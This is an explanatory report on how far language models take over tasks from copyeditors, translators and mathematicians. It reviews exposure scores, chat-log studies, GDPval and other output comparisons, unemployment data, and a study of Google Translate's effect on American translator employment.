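# Which tasks language models take over from copyeditors, translators and mathematicians

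## The three jobs, their tasks, and what counts as displacement

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text on request. People began using them in great numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and now use them to correct prose, translate documents and prove theorems, among other things. Copyeditors, translators and mathematicians make their living from this or similar work. It is hard to establish how much of it machines have taken over, mostly because each of the three jobs involves several activities.

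Economists describe a job as a bundle of tasks, or separable pieces of work. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), an essay by two MIT researchers who study automation, gives the example of a plumber, who fixes pipes but also diagnoses problems, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains matters to customers. A machine that fixed pipes would take over one of her tasks. Its effect on her would depend on her other tasks and on how many more people would have their pipes fixed at the new price.

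### Copyeditors

Copyeditors work on a finished draft, before design and layout. According to *What is copyediting?*, a guide from Britain's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP), some of the work is correcting spelling, grammar and punctuation, and much of the rest is keeping the text consistent. A name or abbreviation has to look the same on page 200 as on page 3, and a character's eyes can't change colour partway through a novel. Copyeditors also make the text more readable by rewording convoluted passages or suggesting headings. CIEP estimates that an experienced copyeditor can edit around 1,000 to 3,000 words of straightforward text an hour, so an 80,000-word book would take roughly 27 to 80 hours.

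According to *Proofreading or copyediting?* (Hunter, 2020), a copyeditor puts references into the chosen style and queries obvious factual errors, but verifying references or doing substantial research is a separate service. Newsrooms seem to divide the work differently. O*NET OnLine's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers*, an entry in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists checking the facts of stories on the internet as an ordinary task. Hunter defines proofreading as the last check for remaining errors, done on laid-out pages after the copyeditor has finished.

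Author queries, which readers of the finished book never see, are questions to the author about things the copyeditor cannot settle alone. *What are queries, and how should an author respond?* (Tomlinson 2024) gives examples such as a citation of Robertson 2019 when the reference list has only Robertson 2018, or a paragraph in which the author promises six variables but explains five. Only the author knows the answer in these cases, so a correction by the copyeditor would be a guess. Tomlinson adds that copyeditors decide what not to query, and make small, uncontroversial changes without asking.

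### Translators

Translators work with written text, while interpreters work with speech or sign. A translator normally collects terminology for the subject, writes a first draft, and then revises it. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, nearly all translators use software, including "translation memories" that retrieve sentences from earlier jobs. Many also correct drafts produced by machine translation software, a task called post-editing.

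Checking a translation involves several tasks, which translation companies may give to different people. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the international standard for the industry, separately defines the translator's own check, revision (comparing the translation with the original), review (reading the translation alone, usually by a specialist in the subject) and proofreading before print. Translators also adapt text for its readers, because slang and cultural references rarely work when translated literally. People who adapt websites or software try to make a product seem native to the country where it is sold. O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* also lists conferring with authors about meaning and discussing requirements and fees with clients.

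Certifying translations is one of a translator's smaller tasks. *Submission and adjudication of benefit requests*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires anyone who submits a foreign-language document to the US immigration service to attach a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that "he or she is competent" to make it. In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) similarly expects a certified translation to carry a statement of accuracy, a date, and the name and contact details of the translator or a company representative. The American rule does not specify how the translator must produce the text, so a machine could draft all of it, but a person would still have to sign the certification.

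### Mathematicians

Research mathematicians choose their problems, which is harder than it may appear because most questions are either hopeless or dull. They search the literature for an existing answer or tools that would help. They look for a proof, a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the claim. Then they check it. Colleagues read it for gaps, or someone rewrites it in a formal language so that a proof assistant (software such as Lean) can verify every step. Mathematicians write up the result so that others can follow it. They also referee papers for journals, mostly without pay, reporting on whether each paper is correct and worth publishing. Most of them teach as well.

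Official statistics define the job differently. The task list in O*NET OnLine's *Mathematicians* includes developing new principles, exploring the consequences of sets of assumptions, reading journals and mentoring, but also designing and breaking encryption systems. It has no entry for refereeing or classroom teaching. The database lists only 2,400 employees in the occupation in 2024, with job titles such as cryptographer and computational scientist. Professors are classified under teaching occupations, so the American employment figures for mathematicians are the wrong data for learning what is happening to the people who prove theorems.

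### Displacement and augmentation

In this report, displacement means that a machine does a task that a paid professional used to do, so clients or employers pay for less of that professional's work. Augmentation means that the professional still does the task, but faster or better with a machine's help.

The clause about buying matters most for mathematicians. Universities pay them a salary for research and teaching together, and nobody buys proofs by the piece. A model can therefore take over the work of finding a proof without any employer buying less mathematics as a result. By this definition, that displaces no one, at least until a university decides it needs fewer mathematicians.

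For translators, post-editing is hard to distinguish from translating with machine suggestions. The ISO definition of post-editing covers someone who corrects the raw output of a translation engine, but not a translator who accepts the same engine's suggestion inside her usual software. The final sentence may be identical in both cases, but the two ways of working differ in who controlled the draft and, usually, in what the client paid for it.

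A professional can lose much of the work on each job and still have as many jobs to do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that clients order 1,000 documents a year, each takes a translator 10 hours, and translators charge €50 an hour and work 1,000 paid hours a year. A document then costs €500, and there is work for 10 translators. If machine drafts cut the time to 5 hours, the price falls to €250. The number of translators still in work then depends on how many more documents clients order at that price.

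| Documents ordered at €250 (invented) | Hours of work | Translators in work | Elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 7,500 | 7.5 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 15,000 | 15 | 1.58 |

The last column gives the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If *ε* is constant, halving the price multiplies orders by 2^*ε*. Each order now needs half the hours, so the number of translators becomes 10 × 2^(*ε* − 1). Employment falls if *ε* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, even though the machine does half the work on each order.

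The table assumes that the whole saving reaches the client. If an agency keeps the price at €500 and pockets the difference, clients have no reason to order more, and five translators are out of work whatever the elasticity. It also assumes that the hourly rate holds. Suppose instead that orders double and all ten translators stay busy, but their rate drops from €50 to €35. A count of jobs would register no change at all, while each translator's income would have fallen by 30 per cent. (Rates for post-editing, which are usually lower per word than for translating from scratch, have a section of their own below.)

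Bank tellers are the familiar historical example of rising demand. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* recounts how cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers, who moved from counting bills to selling services. This is only one case, though, and people retell it partly because it turned out well.

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks a machine takes. In *Expertise*, the journal article behind their essay, Autor and Thompson (2025) start with two American occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did plenty of routine work that software could do. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to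 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson argue that software took the easy part of the accounting job, leaving problems that fewer people could solve, but took the hard part of the inventory job, leaving counting and stocking that almost anyone could do. They find the same pattern across 303 occupations, using the rarity of the words in a task's description to estimate how much expertise it needs.

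This is persuasive up to a point, but online retail also grew in this period and must account for some of the extra warehouse jobs. Two of the model's assumptions also fit editors and translators imperfectly. The first is that the elasticity of demand is above 1, though Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because demand for their output ran out. The second is that workers in the occupation must still do whatever tasks remain, but freelance tasks are easier to separate. CIEP advises that when the budget is tight, copyeditor and client can agree which tasks to leave out, so a client with a machine-corrected text might skip the remaining tasks altogether.

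Autor and Thompson observe that proofreading is an inexpert task for professors but an expert one for editorial assistants. The same software that saves a professor an evening of proofreading removes a good part of the reason for an editorial assistant's job.

### Four kinds of evidence

Exposure scores estimate how much of a job's work a model could do or speed up. Researchers either judge each task on a list or match real conversations with a model to the tasks they resemble. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the second method to estimate that about 36 per cent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. As The Argument points out, these matches show what users asked but not what they did afterwards. Scores cover every occupation at once, so they are useful for deciding where to look. They don't show the direction of the effect (both kinds of clerk were highly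 exposed), and they omit any task missing from the list they use. A score based on O*NET's task list for mathematicians, for example, leaves out refereeing.

Labour-market data on jobs, wages and freelance postings record what work people paid for. They are the only evidence here that can establish displacement in the full sense, but their occupational categories are a weakness. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts interpreters and translators together, so a rise in hospital interpreting can hide a fall in document translation. Its wage figures also exclude the self-employed, who by its count made up 28 per cent of the 73,900 people in that combined occupation in 2025, although one would expect freelance translators' rates to change first. The O*NET category for proofreaders excludes workers who mainly edit copy, yet lists "Copy Editor" as a sample job title. Results can also depend on which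 groups are compared. The Argument cites one set of findings in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed professions fell 16 per cent relative to the least exposed, and another in which highly exposed industries, counting all ages, added jobs faster than the rest.

Some tests give a model and a professional the same piece of work and have judges compare the results, ideally without knowing which is which. OpenAI's GDPval, which is built on real work products, follows this design. Such a test can show whether a model could do a task to a professional standard, but not whether clients have stopped paying people to do it. The result also depends on how the task is presented. In early 2026, on a benchmark called APEX, the best models completed 78 per cent of legal tasks when the steps were set out for them, and about 25 per cent of tasks when they had to work through several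 applications and files on their own. Newer models have since replaced those, but a score still applies only to the format that produced it. Tests also leave out some tasks entirely. For example, a test can't measure how well a model queries an author if there is no author to write to.

Practitioners' reports are accounts that copyeditors, translators and mathematicians give of their own work, whether in complaints, surveys or diaries of model use. They are the only source for tasks missing from official lists and for how plausible output fails when someone tries to use it. They are poor evidence of how often anything happens, because people who have lost clients have a reason to speak up, others leave the profession and stop reporting, and enthusiasts write many blog posts.

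### Difference-in-differences

O*NET's figure for interpreters and translators in 2024 is 75,300, and the Bureau's for 2025 is 73,900. A drop of about 2 per cent in one year could have many causes besides language models. The usual way to narrow them down is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar group that the new technology did not affect.

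Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a freelance site carries 1,000 translation jobs a month in the year before a new model appears and 800 a month in the year after. Over the same period, postings for voice-over work, which the model cannot do, go from 600 to 540. Translation has fallen by 20 per cent and voice-over by 10 per cent. The 10 per cent is an estimate of what would have happened to translation anyway, from a weak economy, say, or from clients leaving the site. The estimated effect of the model is the remainder:

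(−20%) − (−10%) = −10 percentage points, or about 100 translation jobs a month.

Looking at translation alone would have doubled the estimate. Comparing the two groups only afterwards, when translators had 800 postings and the other group had 540, would have suggested that translators were doing well.

The method assumes that, without the model, both groups would have changed at the same rate, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Translation is a difficult case because older translation software was already in use before language models arrived. Models may also have affected the comparison group. If they caused 4 points of voice-over's 10-point fall, the true effect on translation would be 14 points, and the method would have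 understated it.

### Taste and common sense

Practitioners who are dissatisfied with machine output often say it lacks taste or common sense. These are different complaints, though people tend to conflate them in conversation.

Taste is judgement about which of several correct options, or which problem, is worth choosing. A copyeditor uses it to choose between two grammatical versions of a sentence, and to leave alone text that doesn't need changing. Changing such text is over-editing, even if every change is correct. The Center for Engaged Learning, which publishes academic books, tells its authors that many copyediting decisions are subjective and that it will often go with the author's preference as long as readers won't be confused. A translator uses taste to choose between two accurate renderings that feel different, and a mathematician uses it mainly to choose problems.

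Common sense is unstated knowledge of ordinary situations that an output must respect to be useful. The Argument gives an example from early 2026. A reviewer told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that he needed to wash his car and that the car wash was 100 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. The model told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. One question to one model, since replaced, doesn't measure how often such errors happen, but it shows that fluent advice can lack common sense.

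Complaints about common sense and complaints about taste need different tests. Researchers can count failures of common sense because nearly everyone recognizes them once they are pointed out. Failures of taste leave the output correct, and competent judges will disagree about them. CIEP won't endorse a percentage of errors that a copyeditor ought to catch, because it considers some errors subjective. To test taste, researchers can at best ask a panel of professionals which version they prefer and report how much the panel agreed.

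## Occupation scores: what they predicted for the three jobs

The best-known exposure scores date from March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each of the 19,265 tasks in O*NET without lowering the quality. They counted quality as unchanged if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which made the models.

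The researchers called a task directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could save half the time. They gave a separate label to tasks that would need extra software built on top of the model to save that much. Each occupation therefore has a low score, which counts only the directly exposed tasks, and a high score, which counts both kinds. The researchers preferred the score halfway between the two.

Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did the rating separately and put different jobs at the top. On the low score, the human raters ranked interpreters and translators first, with 76.5 per cent of their tasks directly exposed. GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first, with 100 per cent, and proofreaders fifth, with 90.9 per cent. The human raters gave mathematicians 100 per cent only on the high score. The published lists name only the top five occupations for each score, and mathematicians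 missed the human top five on the halfway score, where fifth place stood at 77.8 per cent. Since their high score was 100 per cent, their low score can have been at most about 56 per cent. The human ratings therefore imply that ChatGPT alone could speed up roughly half of a mathematician's tasks at best, compared with all of them in GPT-4's ratings.

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on direct exposure only slightly more often than chance would predict. They gave the same answer about 81 per cent of the time, but each rated only about 15 per cent of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters assigning that many labels at random would agree about 75 per cent of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.22. The human raters did not have to know the jobs. They were the researchers and people who had reviewed model output for OpenAI, and mostly they did not know which occupation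 an activity belonged to. Every task counted equally in the published rankings, so discussing fees with a client weighed as much in a translator's score as translating. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of weighting made barbers look surprisingly exposed.

This forecast is cautious. It gives no dates, and it counts a task as exposed whether the model helps the worker or replaces her, so we can check only whether people went on to use models for the tasks it identified.

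### What people asked a chatbot to do

The first large check came from Microsoft. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations that Americans had with the company's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. They used another model, GPT-4o, to match each conversation to O*NET's 332 broad work activities, once for what the user wanted and once for what the chatbot did. An occupation's score adds up its activities like this:

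score = sum over activities of (common enough? 1 or 0) × completion rate × scope × weight

An activity is common enough if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of usage. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished what the user wanted, as estimated by a model. Scope is the share in which the chatbot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and the weight is how much the activity matters in the job. As an invented example, suppose one activity carries 80 per cent of a job's weight, with a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.6, and the rest of the job is too rare in the logs to count. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.43. If the rest were common enough and had the same completion rate and scope, the score would be 0.54. Scores near 1 are practically out of reach, and the researchers advise comparing occupations with each other and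 ignoring the absolute numbers.

Interpreters and translators scored highest, at 0.49. Mathematicians scored 0.39, and proofreaders and editors 0.37 each. The most likely reason translators came first is that their work consists almost entirely of taking in information and passing it on, which is mostly what people used Copilot for. The activity group "Interpreting information for others", for example, was more common in the logs than in the American workforce. Most other jobs also include some physical work or dealing with people in person.

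Translators' high score does not show that anyone used Copilot in place of a translator, because O*NET's broad activities are shared between occupations. A student who asks what a paragraph means can raise the score of every occupation that involves explaining things. The completion rates are also unreliable, because in a separate validation, human judges agreed only weakly with each other about whether a conversation had achieved its aim, and no better with the model that did the judging.

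Still, the 2023 ratings match these logs fairly well. The correlation between the two, weighted by employment, is 0.73, and the occupation that human raters judged most directly exposed also ranks first in Microsoft's scores. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the earlier forecast underrated proofreaders, but they compared their results with the human ratings, and GPT-4 had already put proofreaders in its top five. For mathematicians, the human ratings seem more accurate than GPT-4's. O*NET lists developing new mathematical principles among their tasks, and it seems very unlikely that ChatGPT in 2023 could have halved the time that takes.

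### Whether workers would accept the output

Chat logs record what people try, but only roughly whether it worked. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study first released in April 2026 and revised in July, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers directly. They wrote about 12,000 realistic assignments based on more than 6,000 O*NET tasks, gave each assignment to five of 41 language models, and had people with experience of the work rate the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant that the output was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than that.

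Over more than 60,000 ratings, 60 per cent of outputs scored at least 7, 49.7 per cent at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models improved quickly, from 60 per cent usable outputs in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Fortune's headline on the April version called AI "minimally sufficient" most of the time. That is fair given how few outputs scored 9, but it omits that about half were at least as good as an average worker's.

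The study has no separate figures for translators, editors or mathematicians, only for the job families they belong to. The usable share was 57.4 per cent for arts and media, which includes translators and editors along with designers and athletes. It was 63.9 per cent for office support, which includes proofreaders, and 55.6 per cent for computing and mathematics. Legal work was lowest, at 49.8 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about any single occupation, and the computing and mathematics family consists overwhelmingly of computing jobs.

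The set-up also suits some language work better than the rest, because each assignment had to contain all the information needed and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Those limits leave room for a short letter, but not for keeping a character's eye colour the same through an 80,000-word novel, or for sending the author a query and waiting for the reply. If the other 40 per cent of outputs need changes and nobody knows in advance which ones, someone still has to read them all.

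### GDPval: comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled test that compares a model's work with a professional's. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, each of which makes up more than 5 per cent of the American economy. Within each sector, the researchers chose up to five occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60 per cent of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 assignments, 30 for each occupation, with the reference files a colleague would get. A typical assignment takes an expert about seven hours.

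The published results come from a subset of 220 assignments, five per occupation. Other experts from the same occupation received the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and the rest by models. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed about 71 per cent of the time, which suggests that judgments of professional quality are partly a matter of taste.

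In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, beat or equalled the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o did so in 12.5 per cent. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have come out since, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so the April figures are still the ones to use. A tie counts in the model's favour, so two equally good professionals would each score above 50 per cent against the other. Even so, the rise from 48 to 85 per cent in about seven months makes the 2025 results a poor guide to what models can do now.

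#### Editors and plain text

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* named editors among the occupations where Claude Opus 4.1 matched or outpaced professionals. But The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported a result from the same paper that seems to point the other way, since editors presumably work in plain text. When the assignment called for plain text, Claude won only 14 per cent of the time and GPT-5 only 22 per cent. For PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, Claude won between 45 and 48 per cent of the time.

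Both results can be true because they group the same 220 assignments differently, one by occupation and the other by file type. An editor's assignment may well end in a formatted document, in which case it counts under that file type. The plain-text group also includes work from other occupations, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that its jobs and tasks differ from those that call for formatted files. The group is small, too, because PDFs, spreadsheets and miscellaneous formats make up over 80 per cent of the deliverables, and plain text and slides share the remainder. The editors' result comes from even fewer assignments, only five.

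The Decoder suggests that graders favor attractive layout, and that models lose this advantage in plain text. This fits the graders' comments on Claude, which mainly praised its formatting and slide design. If The Decoder is right, the result for editors may partly reflect presentation, and a copyeditor who works on a manuscript before design and layout does the part of the job where the models of 2025 looked weakest. O*NET's "Editors" category also includes people who plan and commission material. GDPval is therefore only indirect evidence about copyediting, and the tests that compared ChatGPT with professional editors on the same text are more useful.

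GDPval does not include translators, proofreaders or mathematicians because it chose occupations by total pay. The 2,400 mathematicians counted by O*NET would each have to earn $750,000 a year to match even the $1.80 billion total for concierges, who are included. The table compares the four measures.

| Occupation | Eloundou and colleagues: tasks directly exposed | Tomlinson and colleagues: score from chat logs | Mertens and colleagues: usable unedited, whole job family | Patwardhan and colleagues: in GDPval? |
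|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 76.5% (human raters) | 0.49 | 57.4% | No |
| Proofreaders | 90.9% (GPT-4) | 0.37 | 63.9% | No |
| Editors | Outside the top five | 0.37 | 57.4% | Yes |
| Mathematicians | 100% (GPT-4); at most about 56% (human raters) | 0.39 | 55.6% | No |

#### The cost of checking

GDPval also includes an estimate of how much time a model saves once someone has checked its work. On average an expert needed 404 minutes to do an assignment and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 finished in a few minutes, about 90 times faster than the expert. But suppose the expert reviews the attempt and does the whole job herself whenever it falls short, which with GPT-5 was 61 per cent of the time. The expected time is then

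109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes,

plus the few minutes the model takes, so the work goes only 1.12 times as fast. Putting GPT-5.5's 84.9 per cent into the same sum, and leaving everything else alone, gives about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast. Well over half of that time is checking. A client who skips the check saves far more, and takes on the risk. When other experts looked again at the assignments GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3 per cent of the failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

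The assignments leave out much of an editor's or translator's job. The prompt supplies the context, each task allows one attempt, and tasks that depend on communication between people are excluded. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length, so that GPT-5 had to work out where to look and what format to use, it did worse.

### Unemployment and pay after ChatGPT

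If high scores led quickly to lost jobs, unemployment should have risen in the exposed occupations after 2022. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) looked for this rise in the US government's monthly unemployment survey from January 2010 to August 2025. They scored each occupation by the share of its O*NET tasks that appeared in people's conversations with Claude, then compared the more exposed half with the less exposed half.

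A plain difference-in-differences gave a 1.2 percentage point rise in unemployment, but the two halves had already been moving differently before ChatGPT, so the parallel-trends assumption failed. The researchers therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares each exposed occupation with a group of less exposed ones, weighted so that the group's past matches the occupation's as closely as possible. This removed the effect on unemployment almost entirely. Weekly earnings, however, rose by $89 more in the exposed occupations than in the comparison group, in 2010 prices.

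The finding on unemployment is easier to believe than the one on pay. The survey caps very high earnings, and in April 2024 it changed the cap from a fixed $2,884 a week to the average earnings of the top 3 per cent. Exposed occupations pay more, so the change would have affected them more. Their earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025, so some of the $89 could come from the new cap. The design is also coarse, because it counts an occupation just above the middle as fully exposed and treats November 2022 as the moment everyone gained access, although people adopted the tools over years.

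Other studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues have conflicting results. A Danish survey of 11 occupations found no significant effect on earnings or hours. American payroll records showed the fall among 22- to 25-year-olds already mentioned, while older workers in the same jobs gained. The effect on young workers would barely show in an average over all ages. Another study linked higher exposure to lower employment and shorter hours, and a fourth found gains in both wages and employment in exposed sectors.

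A high score has not by itself meant fewer jobs, for several reasons. The threshold in the 2023 scores is saving half the time. In the invented example of ten translators above, the effect of that same saving on jobs depended on demand, which the scores don't measure. The scores also don't separate a job's easy tasks from its expert ones, and in Autor and Thompson's account, whether pay rises or falls depends on which kind is automated. Using a model also takes work. Mertens and colleagues gave their model every fact it needed, but a firm has to gather those facts, fit the tool into its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

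Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to freelancers, who include many translators and proofreaders. The survey counts people as unemployed only if they have no work and are looking for some, so a translator whose commissions have halved still counts as employed. The falls in freelance demand after ChatGPT, described in a later section, could therefore be severe without raising the unemployment rate.

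## Google Translate and the employment of American translators

Unemployment figures capture job losses, but not an occupation that stops growing because fewer people enter it. Translators are the best group for studying this slower effect because they have competed with free software for so long. Google launched Google Translate in 2006 and released it as a phone app in 2010. Around 2016 it began moving the service to neural networks, which translated markedly better than earlier software, according to Michigan Public (2024).

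Two Oxford researchers, Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025), studied how the spread of Google Translate affected translators' jobs. Their estimates cover 2010 to 2023, which includes only about a year of ChatGPT, so this case mostly concerns systems older than language models.

### How the study worked

The app became available across the whole country at once, so an ordinary difference-in-differences had no control group without access. Llanos-Paredes and Frey instead compared 695 local labour markets, roughly cities and their commuting areas, where people took up Google Translate at different rates. If machine translation takes work from translators, their employment should have grown more slowly where its use grew more.

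Google doesn't publish how much text each city translates, so the researchers used how often people in each area searched for Google Translate. Frey describes this measure as regional interest in Google Translate in an essay about the study for the Convoco foundation.

A simple comparison of cities could mislead in either direction. In a city with many new immigrants, people will probably search for Google Translate more, and schools and hospitals will probably hire more interpreters, which would hide any harm to translators. Where translators are already scarce or expensive, people may turn to free software instead, which would make the software appear to have caused the shortage.

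Economists deal with this by finding an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use the software but has no other route to translators' jobs. They then look only at the part of the use that the instrument accounts for. In the simplest case the calculation is

effect of use on job growth = (effect of instrument on job growth) ÷ (effect of instrument on use).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instrument raises use of Google Translate by 2 per cent and lowers translators' job growth by 1.4 percentage points. Each extra 1 per cent of use then lowers job growth by 0.7 points. The weak point is the assumption that the instrument affects translators' jobs only through use of Google Translate. Researchers can't fully test this, so they have to argue for it.

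Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that their instrumental-variable estimates and several placebo regressions support the negative relationship. A placebo regression repeats the analysis where the software should make no difference, such as in an unrelated occupation. An effect there would suggest that fast-adopting cities differed in some other way.

### The estimated effect

Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives the central estimate as a 0.71 per cent drop in translators' job growth for a slight rise in the use of Google Translate. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, states this more precisely as a loss of about 0.7 percentage points of growth for each 1 per cent increase in use. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would otherwise have appeared nationwide between 2010 and 2023, or some 2,150 a year.

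That is a large effect for software that made obvious mistakes for much of the period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023. The estimate implies that there would have been about 106,000 without Google Translate, so the software cut the total by roughly a quarter.

The national total of 28,000 missing jobs is also less certain than the comparison between cities, which shows only that high-use places did worse than low-use ones. Calculating the total requires assuming that software used in one city affects translators only in that city, but translators work remotely. If a Chicago firm stops paying a translator in Portland, the loss appears in Portland's figures and makes Chicago's use of the software look less harmful than it was. Such spillovers would make the total too low.

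Llanos-Paredes and Frey also examined translators' wages, but neither their abstract nor Frey's essay gives the results. Official figures show that translators' pay has fallen relative to other workers'. In 2016, according to the trade publication Slator, the median interpreter or translator earned $46,120, about 25 per cent more than the median American worker. By 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure was $60,170, and the lead had shrunk to 18 per cent. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) says the relative decline began around 2010 and that typical pay is now below the average for the whole economy. Translators can earn less than the average but more than the median because a few very high earners pull up the average and barely move the median. None of these national figures has a comparison group, so they don't show that Google Translate caused the decline.

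The study also found a change in jobs other than translation, such as a receptionist job that requires Spanish. Across millions of job adverts, demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German weakened where people used machine translation more. Frey says the declines were milder in IT and engineering, and suggests that technical roles still need languages for complicated conversations. This seems plausible, but employers in those fields may instead have been short of candidates generally and kept listing the same requirements. Either way, dropping Spanish from an advert isn't displacement as defined here, because the employer was never buying a translator's work.

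### Slower growth, then a fall

The summary of the researchers' VoxEU column, *Lost in translation* (2025), reports "a decline in translator employment" in areas where Google Translate was used heavily. Frey's essay says that fewer jobs emerged than expected. Frey's wording fits the national figures better, at least until about 2020.

The two official series on translator employment both come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* and the later releases for May 2011, May 2020 and May 2023 count only employees. The Bureau's occupational handbook also includes the self-employed.

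| Year | Employees only | All jobs, including self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,410 | |
| 2011 | 47,950 | |
| 2016 | | 68,200 |
| 2020 | 56,920 | |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 78,300 |
| 2024 | | 75,300 |
| 2025 | | 73,900 |
| 2035 (projected) | | 75,400 |

The number of employees grew by about 9.5 per cent a year between 2004 and 2011, and by 1.9 per cent a year between 2011 and 2020. If the earlier rate had continued, there would have been about 142,000 employees in 2023, about 91,000 more than the Bureau found. The 28,000 missing jobs that the study attributes to Google Translate make up less than a third of that gap. Growth as fast as in the 2000s rarely lasts, so much of the slowdown probably had nothing to do with software.

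The evidence for an absolute fall is newer and weaker. Between 2020 and 2023 the number of employees dropped by 5,360, or 9 per cent. Based on the Bureau's published margins of error, the drop is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also spans the pandemic, and nearly all of it came before ChatGPT's release.

The handbook's job count fell by 4,400 between 2023 and 2025. Slator reports that self-employed people held 32 per cent of the jobs in 2023, which is about 25,100. In 2025 they held 28 per cent, or about 20,700. Almost the whole fall was therefore among the self-employed, while the number of employees barely changed. The shares are rounded, so the exact split is uncertain, but the self-employed lost at least 3,600 jobs. Some of them may have taken staff jobs while some staff left the occupation.

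The Financial Times calculates that translators' share of all American employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak. That share falls faster than the number of translators' jobs because total employment has been growing.

The Bureau wrongly projected that the occupation would grow by 18 per cent between 2016 and 2026, to 80,300 jobs. It now expects 2 per cent growth between 2025 and 2035, which would still leave fewer jobs than there were in 2023. Part of its reasoning is that interpreters, especially of American Sign Language, are in demand for video calls with deaf people. For translators, it judges that computers can't yet match human work in most cases.

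The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will improve at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where it has convincing evidence of a lasting change, according to the notes to its *Employment Projections* (2026). If AI improves faster than earlier technology did, as it has so far, the small projected rise could easily turn out to be a fall.

### What the figures leave out

Translation companies have objected to the study, and some of their objections are good. In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes describes the objections of Gabriel Fairman, whose company, Bureau Works, sells translation software. Fairman argues that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read a web page, whereas large companies buy translation through procurement departments and long contracts. If so, searches would show very little about the market where translators earn their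 living.

A search for Google Translate isn't a purchase, but search interest can still stand in for use if it is higher where people use more machine translation at work as well as at home. If searches were unrelated to use at work, the study would probably find no effect, unless searches also tracked something else that hurt translators' jobs. The study uses an instrument and placebo regressions to guard against that. A harder problem is that people who have the app on their phones no longer need to search for it, so search interest could level off in the cities that use it most.

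Fairman also points out that agencies rely on freelancers they already know and seldom advertise, so fewer adverts needn't mean less work. This is true, but it doesn't affect the translator result, because the researchers used local employment data for that and adverts for the language-skills result.

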